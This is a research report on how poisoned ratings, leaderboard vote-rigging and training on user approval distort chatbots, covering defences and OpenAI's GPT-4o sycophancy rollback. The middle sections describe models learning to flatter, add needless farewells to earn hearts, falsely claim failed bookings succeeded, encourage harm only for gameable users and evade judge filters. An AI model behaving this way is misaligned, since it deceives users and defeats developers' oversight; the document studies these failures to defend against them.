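Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that even careful raters disagree about replies to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. They gave four computer science students unlimited time to judge such replies, and the students' agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is no better than chance. Low agreement on such questions is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and an attacker can hide by asking them. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users' overall rankings of models instead, because people who disagree about single replies tend to agree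 more about which models are better.

Another approach is to let different groups have different right answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a statistical model that estimates a separate answer for each group of annotators, along with each person's tendency to answer carelessly. In simulations with an 80 percent majority and a 20 percent minority, older methods became worse at recovering the minority's answers as the groups disagreed about more items, while NUTMEG stayed accurate for both. Its estimates of each person's reliability also correlated more strongly with the truth (0.81, compared with 0.58 for an older method).

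NUTMEG works only if developers know which group each rater belongs to and several people judge the same item. A private chat has one rater, and asking users for their religion or ethnicity to filter thumbs ratings would create a new privacy problem. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could infer groups from behaviour, but this is risky with hostile users, because 50 trolls who coordinate their ratings also behave like a group with its own opinion.

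A simpler way to limit the harm is to give doubtful users less weight instead of removing them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that excluding inconsistent annotators can discard valid evidence along with the noise, and describes giving more weight to people who are more consistent. Reducing a user's weight by half preserves some of an honest dissenter's influence, but it also lets a troll keep some.

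### Making accounts expensive

Limits on accounts don't depend on anyone's opinions, so they are fairer to dissenters. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for what an attack on a comparison site costs:

cost = (N/m, rounded up) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of identifying the models

Here N is the number of actions the attacker needs, and m is the number the site allows per account. Without limits, one account is enough, and the attacker pays little beyond the roughly $440 cost of training classifiers to recognise each model's writing. Login requirements raise the cost of an account, particularly if each account needs a phone number. A CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs) raises the cost of each action. Refusing repeated prompts adds about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker has to train a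 new classifier each time.

These defences work better against vote-rigging than against poisoned ratings. The 206,000-question attack described earlier would need 4,120 accounts at 50 questions each. An attacker who wants 200 poisoned ratings in a chatbot's training data needs only 20 accounts at ten ratings each, and doesn't have to identify any models. A developer can make this harder by letting people rate as much as they like but training on only two ratings per account. The attacker then needs 100 accounts, and honest users notice no difference.

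Identity checks work only if one person can't cheaply get many identities. People can buy accounts, and an attacker with enough money can pay real people to vote. Checks based on internet addresses are even weaker, because attackers can keep changing their address. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 questions to Chatbot Arena and got past its bot detection. They cast only tie votes to avoid affecting the rankings. Requiring login may also change what honest users ask, because they are no longer anonymous.

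A site can also compare each account's votes with the usual pattern and flag accounts whose votes would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. In simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but missed those who copied the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed the copiers, but gave everyone else a less accurate ranking. Even when the test works perfectly, a 1 percent threshold flags about 10,000 of every million honest users, and people with unusual tastes are more likely to be among them.

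### Trusted data and delay

A developer can avoid the gaslight failure by checking users against labels from people it trusts. FLTrust, a 2020 method for training one model on data held by many participants, takes this approach. The developer keeps a small clean dataset and calculates how the model would change if it learned from that data alone. It then gives each participant's proposed change more weight the more closely it points in the same direction.

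A chatbot developer can apply the idea by training the checking model on crowdworkers' labels instead of users' ratings. Meta's experience suggests that a few thousand would be enough for a useful model. However many gaslight trolls join the demo, they then can't change the standard that the filter applies to them. (Some developers use a language model as the judge, and the next section describes how such a filter did against manipulative replies.)

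The method assumes that the trusted labels cover the subject that hostile users target, and that the people who gave those labels can judge other users fairly. Neither assumption is certain to hold. Crowdworkers can't judge claims about a village doctor they know nothing about, and if they all come from one country, the filter will treat other countries' manners as errors.

Waiting before training gives the developer time to notice, for example, that 40 new accounts praised the same false claim in one week. It also lets the developer judge an account on a month of ratings instead of one day's. Waiting helps only if someone looks for such patterns and the attacker is impatient, since attackers can open accounts months early and behave well until they need them. A system that retrains every five hours loses most of this protection, though it could still hold back ratings from new accounts.

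### Limiting the influence of bad ratings

Some bad ratings will get past any filter, so researchers have also changed the training itself. One correction for random mistakes, which Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied to DPO in 2024, assumes that a known share ε of the labels are reversed:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

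On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that the true labels would have produced, but only if mistakes are spread evenly across the data. Suppose 1 percent of all labels are false (ε = 0.01) and every false label concerns the same small bank. All the labels about that bank may be false, yet the correction still treats 99 percent of them as true.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) presents versions of DPO designed for an attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels wherever they do most harm. Their guarantees depend on that limit, but a developer doesn't know how many labels an attacker has reversed. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack by Wu and colleagues that manipulated models by reversing only 0.3 percent of the labels, and notes that most research in this area demonstrates weaknesses without exploring how to detect or correct them.

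People can also distort training without wanting to damage the model. A user who likes short answers may rate every long one as terrible to push the chatbot further towards brevity. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

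They also proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method can do as badly as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof draws on a classic voting result that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options, and neither is a sensible way to train a chatbot for thousands of people.

One proposed compromise uses medians. Suppose five users' ratings imply that they value brevity at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The mean is 3.2 and the median is 3. If one of the users at 4 exaggerates to 100, the mean rises to 22.4, but the median stays at 3. The method estimates how much each user values each feature of a reply, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about errors in those estimates. The amount a user can gain by lying shrinks as each person gives more ratings.

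That last condition is a serious obstacle for a public demo, where few people rate enough replies for anyone to estimate their preferences. The theory also assumes that a reply's value is a weighted sum of its features. Fake accounts can still shift the median, since each counts as a person. The median can also fail to reflect the needs of a large minority. If 400 of 1,000 users are blind and badly need replies that work with a screen reader, while the other 600 don't care, the median value users place on that feature is zero.

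### Looking for planted facts

A developer that can't recognise false ratings can still look for their effects, but it needs to ask the model about the particular subjects that users have been rating. General tests of ability won't reveal the effects; scores on them barely changed in Hillel and colleagues' experiments. The developer can take claims from highly rated replies, especially on subjects that only a few accounts have raised, and ask the model plain questions about them before and after training. If an answer changes, someone should read the ratings on that subject.

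A developer can also leave out ratings of replies that mostly repeat the user's message. Hillel and colleagues' simulated attacker told the chatbot to flip a coin and give one of two sentences depending on the result, then rewarded the false one, so the attacker was praising words from their own prompt. This filter also excludes honest feedback on proofreading, and an attacker may find a less obvious prompt.

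The false claims about the invented animal showed up in answers to multiple-choice questions but not to open ones, so a developer who asked only open questions would have missed them. To detect insecure code, the developer would have to run a security scanner on programs that the new model writes.

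## How training on approval changes a model's behaviour

Honest ratings can also make a model worse. Preference tuning makes a reply more likely if people approve of it, whatever their reason. Some approve because the reply was correct or useful, and others because it agreed with them, cheered them up or let them keep a false belief. Unless another part of the reward distinguishes between these reasons, the model learns to write replies that win approval for any of them.

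### An example with two replies

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. One possible reply points out the flaw, and the other praises the plan. The developer's main reward model, trained on experts' judgments, scores the honest reply 0.10 higher. A second model, which predicts users' approval, scores the flattering reply 0.30 higher. If the developer adds the approval score with weight w, the flattering reply wins when:

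0.30 × w > 0.10, or w > 1/3

Suppose a chatbot scores replies by combining ratings from experts, who prefer an honest reply, with ratings from users, who prefer a flattering one. If it always picks the highest-scoring reply, it gives the honest reply until the weight on users' ratings passes a certain threshold, and then gives the flattering one, even though neither group's ratings have changed.

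Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot less abruptly, because it penalises moving away from the old version. By the formula behind DPO, the new odds of flattery are the old odds multiplied by exp((0.30w − 0.10)/β). The values in the table are for an assumed old flattery rate of 20 percent and a β of 0.05.

| Weight on approval | Flattering reply's advantage in score | Chance of flattery after training |
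|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 3% |
| 0.1 | −0.07 | 6% |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 10% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 40% |
| 1 | +0.20 | 93% |

Even at a weight below one third, the approval score therefore increases flattery. At 0.2, the chatbot flatters three times as often as it would have without the score. A developer who compared it only with the old version would see flattery fall by half and might credit the new reward for the drop.

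The threshold also varies between conversations, so no single weight is safe for all of them. If the experts' model scores the honest reply only 0.02 higher, the choice flips at a weight of about 0.07. Gaps this small are most likely where experts find it hard to say which reply is better, as with advice about a marriage, and users may want agreement most in those conversations.

### When preference training increases agreement

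Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition. Take messages that contain a false belief, and let p be the share of replies that agree with it before training. Then:

change in that share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over the correcting replies, and Z is the same average over all replies. For the business plan, with a weight of 0.5, the formula gives a rise of 20 percentage points, which matches the table.

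The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the chatbot never agrees with the false belief, because training then has no agreement to strengthen. The poisoning attack by Hillel and colleagues depended on the same fact. A chatbot is therefore fairly safe if it almost always gives the right answer, but not if it sometimes agrees with the false belief.

The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. If the reward model gives a few flattering replies extremely high scores, strong training can increase flattery even though honest replies score better on average. Light training on the same reward might reduce flattery, so a short trial run can mislead a developer about the effects of a longer one.

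Shapira and colleagues traced the reward model's bias to people's comparisons of agreeing and correcting replies. Under their assumptions, agreeing replies score higher on average if the average log-odds of raters choosing them is positive. Suppose raters choose agreement 60 percent of the time in four comparisons and 10 percent of the time in a fifth. The average log-odds is about −0.1, so corrections score slightly higher, because the raters' strong preference for correction in one comparison outweighs their mild preference for agreement in the other four.

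Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the best-scoring reply from a larger set made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and more accurate on the others.

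So the same training corrects most misconceptions and reinforces a large minority of them. Overall accuracy could still rise. The test used questions with known answers, and a reward model probably has less information for judging a reply when a user asks whether a friend behaved badly.

The paper conjectures, but does not test, that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because someone who holds a false belief will like having it confirmed, while an independent rater may not share that belief. This is the paper's most important point for public demos, where users always rate replies to their own messages.

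Comparisons of finished models broadly support the link between preference training and sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. Shapira and colleagues, however, cite older studies in which sycophancy increased with size. Newer models may be better at keeping to correct factual answers, which would help less with questions of taste or personal judgment.

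### Models that change the people who rate them

In the business-plan example, users' tastes stayed the same while the chatbot changed. A popular chatbot can also change what its users want, or which users stay to rate it, so the next version learns from different ratings.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Suppose a flattering chatbot has 1,000 users. Half like flattery and approve of 90 percent of its replies, and the other half approve of 50 percent. In each round of training, 5 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second stop using it. After five rounds, about 387 users from the first group and 164 from the second remain, and the approval rate has risen from 70 to 78 percent without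 any reply getting better.

The theory also predicts that a change in training method can make a system exploit such shifts, even if its reward stays the same. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now, but cooperating earns a full point more on the next turn. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and with ordinary training methods agents usually did. When the researchers instead trained many agents at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, agents often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now to improve their own future conditions.

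In a simulated news service, the same selection improved the recommender's accuracy sooner and shifted users' interests further. The simulation was built so that users' interests would drift, so it can't show how strong the effect is in a real product. But a developer who releases several chatbots and keeps whichever one users like best makes a similar selection, even if each chatbot was trained only on immediate ratings.

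Krueger and colleagues also tried moving agents between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from what it had done earlier. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied where repeated retraining leads. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own use produces.

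One of their examples leads to a simple formula that also works for flattery. Let θₜ be the amount of flattery in version t, and suppose each retraining gives users the amount they have come to reward:

θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ

Here μ is the amount users would reward if the chatbot had no influence on them, and ε is how much exposure increases their taste for it. If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.5, successive versions contain 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, settling at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.4, twice what users originally wanted. If ε is 1 or more, the amount keeps growing. Once the system settles, the chatbot matches its ratings exactly, which an engineer could easily mistake for success.

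Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss has a suitable shape and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, the model it converges on is close to the optimal one. Language models don't meet these conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the worst available model.

Calling a model optimal means only that it predicts as well as possible. In *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways a system can reduce its errors. It can learn about people as they are, or steer them until they are easier to predict.

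In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which of a person's preferences a system should serve when the system can change them. They added a variable for the person's state of mind to the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The system's actions can alter that state, and that state determines how the person rates each action.

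In the paper's main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings add up to zero after two steps and to a positive total from the third onwards, so a system that maximises this total will convert him if it plans that far ahead. Planning over a shorter period does not prevent harm in every case. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

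Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences count and found a serious flaw in each. Serving people's original preferences can hold them to ones they would have outgrown. Serving their final preferences gives the system an incentive to shape those preferences, and the researchers argue that ordinary training on human ratings comes close to this rule. A stricter rule lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to inaction, but in many cases the system then does nothing.

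On all these accounts, approval can rise because the users have changed. None of them gives a value of ε for a real chatbot.

### Meta's "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports an unusually detailed test by Meta on live users. A team trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn "love" reactions, the heart emojis that users add to about 0.1 percent of messages.

The team chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, which it defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after starting. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a user's first-day reactions to messages, the odds of retention were 8 percent higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. The team controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already enjoy chatbots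 may be more likely both to give hearts and to stay.

The researchers then trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, a tenth of which had received one. It scored a message with a heart above one without about 85 percent of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the actual change in users' hearts. However, the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised proper refusals.

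The team trained three chatbots, all with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but with different weights for love (0, 0.1 and 0.3). It then randomly assigned users to the chatbots, each of which received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
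| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is about 280 extra hearts per million messages, over a baseline of roughly 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to about 19 percent. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length.

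Meta's chatbots trained on hearts also learned to say goodbye, because users often gave hearts, like the thumbs-ups described earlier, at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When hearts were given the highest weight in training, the chatbot began adding affectionate farewells to conversations that weren't ending, and it said goodbye turn after turn to one user who typed gibberish. Both chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Cursor's Composer had learned to ask needless questions.

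The team reported visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, but the version trained at 0.1 seems to show it too. Its goodbyes nearly tripled, and in one of the paper's examples it answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, although both test scores were worse than the baseline at both weights. The fall in safety was small and did not grow with the weight, but helpfulness fell much further at 0.3 than at 0.1.

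The experiment is strong evidence that training on approval changes how a chatbot behaves with real people, and that the chatbot can learn habits that are merely correlated with approval. It did not measure whether users were better off.

### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Needless farewells are annoying but mostly harmless. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval could also teach dangerous behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and repeatedly applied KTO to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They invented four kinds of task in which a harmful reply could earn approval:

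| Task | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
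| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The initial model rarely behaved this way except in some of the advice tasks. KTO produced the behaviour using only the ordinary random variation in the model's responses.

At first every simulated user was gameable, meaning that harmful methods could get positive feedback from them. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would object to harmful advice. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users, of whom as few as 2 percent were gameable. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

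Honest advice pleases most users and encouragement pleases the rest, so a model gets the most approval by giving each group what it prefers. This behaviour resembles a backdoor triggered by a kind of person, except that no attacker has to plant it. It is also hard to notice, because if 98 percent of users get good advice, both the average rating and a small random sample of conversations will look fine.

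Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, a pattern they called "RL-induced motivated reasoning". A developer who checked the reasoning only for openly hostile plans would probably have missed the problem.

### Defences that moved the problem

One defence, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, had little effect on the therapy task even when those examples made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have made a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful.

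The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a simple instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

On the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge had more trouble detecting this. Users might too, because they would soon discover a missing ticket but might never suspect the advice. On the therapy and politics tasks, the judge removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that the judge had passed.

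Standard tests did little to reveal the behaviour. Training often left the model's scores on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test unchanged, and when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores showed no difference. A general test is unlikely to include the particular cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues concluded that developers need to examine conversations like those used in training.

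One objection is that the researchers simulated users who reward harm and then found that a small model gave them what they rewarded. The researchers concede that their simulated feedback is not representative, and that the advice task in particular is unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority of such users is enough because the model can identify them. They also reproduced the harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Repeatedly releasing such models to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, but the researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators.

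That reply is persuasive that the behaviour is possible, but less so about how often it would occur. The simulated users were far more consistent than live ones. A real chatbot would also need enough feedback from vulnerable people, and clear enough signs of who they were, to learn to treat them differently. A chatbot that remembers its users would have more of those signs. The experiment is a good reason to look for targeted harm, but its 2 percent figure should not be read as the share of users at risk or as a level below which users are safe.

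### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested newer models on less extreme tasks. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages, and the models trained on the winners. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

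The table gives results for training with comments. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50 percent would mean no improvement.

| Task and fault | Model | Win rate | Messages with the fault before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
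| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Many of the false claims were small. A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80 when the news article had reported at least 78. Details like these make a message more vivid, and an audience without the facts has no reason to object.

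El and Zou also looked for populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harm rose in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate while winning more often. As Shapira and colleagues' formula would suggest, training on approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40 percent, but that is only about four more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products. The increase in its social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to dismiss. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results those figures come from different training methods.

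Real people preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training to those it wrote before in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. A model can therefore learn to please people by training on feedback from a simulated audience. El and Zou did not test whether those people noticed the false claims or would have minded them.

### How agreement affects people

The theories of changing users assume that chatbots change people. The advice experiments by Cheng and colleagues supplied some evidence of this, but had no neutral chatbot for comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with one that presented several points of view without taking sides, and two of its studies added a chatbot that challenged users. It found that agreement from AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding over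 time.

If that effect is common, ε in the retraining formula would be greater than zero. People who find their friends more tiring may turn to the chatbot more often and value its agreement more. This is an inference, since the study did not retrain a chatbot on its participants' ratings.

Knowing about sycophancy may protect people only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models an imaginary user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. If this user suspects that the chatbot may be sycophantic, a spiral into confident false belief becomes much less likely but can still happen. The user soon detects extreme sycophancy, so moderate sycophancy can be harder to guard against. Real people reason less carefully than this, and a developer shouldn't rely on a warning label to offset the sycophancy that training has produced.

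### Asking for approval later

One remedy is to change when people judge a reply. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes studying how users' judgments of a reply change after the conversation. *RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by showing raters simulated consequences of a reply before they judge it. Compared with ordinary training on human feedback, this method produced lower immediate satisfaction but higher ratings in hindsight, more real benefit and less regret.

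Simulated hindsight is only as good as the simulation. It is fairly easy to simulate whether a laptop will run a certain program but much harder to simulate how an estranged sister will respond to a letter.

Waiting for real consequences avoids that problem, but Meta's team found long-term signals such as retention much harder to model than hearts. Carroll and colleagues raise a deeper problem, that people may approve of having been persuaded by the chatbot. A developer can reduce this problem by asking users what happened as well as how they feel about it, because "Did you get the ticket?" is harder to game than "Was the assistant helpful?"

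### Limiting what approval can change

Capping the weight on approval is simple, and Meta's results suggest that it limits the damage. But the version with a weight of 0.1 already showed some of the same bad behaviour, and a cap chosen to limit harm in the average conversation may still allow it in unusual ones. Such a cap might not prevent the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because a change in how the model treats 2 percent of users barely affects an average.

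Part of the trouble in Meta's experiment may have come from how it combined the scores. Each score had its own set of prompts, so on the prompts for love, the reward did not favour a helpful reply over one that was only lovable. The team suggested counting love only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. In the business-plan example, the flattering reply would then score too low on helpfulness for its approval to count. Users' tastes would affect only the choice between honest replies, perhaps in favour of the kinder one. This is better than a cap alone, provided the main reward model can detect flattery.

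Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty, λ, from replies that agree with a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing such agreement:

λ = β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the business-plan example, with a weight of 0.5, λ is 0.05 and the chance of flattery stays at 20 percent instead of rising to 40. The penalty changes the rest of the training as little as possible, but it leaves the model as sycophantic as before. It also requires a detector to recognise both the user's false belief and the model's agreement with it, and a model could learn kinds of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

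### Keeping users' approval out of the reward

A developer can also train only on the judgments of people who were not in the conversation. The model usually has no information about these annotators, so it can't adapt its flattery to each of them as it can to a user. The developer can then choose which comparisons to train on. *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of its social chatbots, describes using annotators' preferences as the main reward and filtering out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to favour those features.

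Independent annotators reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Annotators also follow the developer's aims. For example, Meta asked its annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were.

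Approval can also influence a model's behaviour when the developer chooses which version to release. Meta tested its social chatbots on live users for a week at a time, and seven of the eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4 percent on one measure. A developer who keeps the versions that do best in such tests is selecting for approval, even if no user ratings enter the training data. Krueger and colleagues' agents learned through this kind of selection to change their own future conditions.

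For a demo that gives personal advice or companionship, the safest choice is to keep users' approval out of the reward, because users may enjoy the chatbot's faults. The developer can still use ratings to decide which conversations to send to annotators, including a sample of those users rated highly. Users of a coding tool can check more of the result, so the case is better for giving approval a small weight among replies that have already passed tests for correctness and security. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update is covered in the next section, was a general assistant used for both kinds of work.

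## Testing an update before release and withdrawing a bad one

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. Staff had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. OpenAI published two unusually detailed accounts of how the model, which was trained partly on users' approval, passed those tests.

### The GPT-4o update

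Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation |
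| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a short account |
| Friday 2 May | Published a longer one |

The Decoder (2025) reported that all free users had the old version by 29 April and that paying users would get it later that day.

OpenAI found that, besides praising people, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described reports that it had supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

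OpenAI could change the system prompt quickly because that needed no training. But a system prompt affects a model's replies less than training does, as OpenAI later acknowledged, so the company still had to restore the old weights. It had kept those weights, so it could restore them in a day.

### What changed in training

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it gave a more complicated explanation. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

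The business-plan example from the previous section, where the experts' score favoured honesty by 0.10 and the approval score favoured flattery by 0.30, shows how harmless changes can combine badly. In the table, v is the weight on the experts' score and w the weight on approval:

| Change | v | w | Honest reply's advantage (0.10v) | Flattering reply's advantage (0.30w) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
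| None | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | Honest |
| Approval added | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.075 | Honest |
| Experts' score weakened | 0.7 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | Honest |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.075 | Flattering |

An engineer who tested each change separately would have approved both.

We don't know how closely this matches what happened. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither account reports that OpenAI retrained the model without one of the changes. The episode is good evidence that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but not that it was the only cause.

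A developer can learn more by training one version with every change and others that each omit one change. With three changes, this takes four training runs, while training every combination would take eight.

### How it passed the checks

| Check | What it covered | Why the update passed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, on fixed sets of prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy |
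| Expert trials | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers thought it slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health | The tests that could block a release did not cover flattery of ordinary users |
| A/B tests | Thumbs, choices between two replies, and patterns of use | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

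OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test to enforce that rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model with "different goals than they want for it".

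The A/B test had a different weakness. It counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether earning more of these ratings was good for users. A developer who adds a reward should judge the new model on something the reward does not measure.

### Approval against unease

Some experts felt uneasy about the update, although its test results were good. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the experts.

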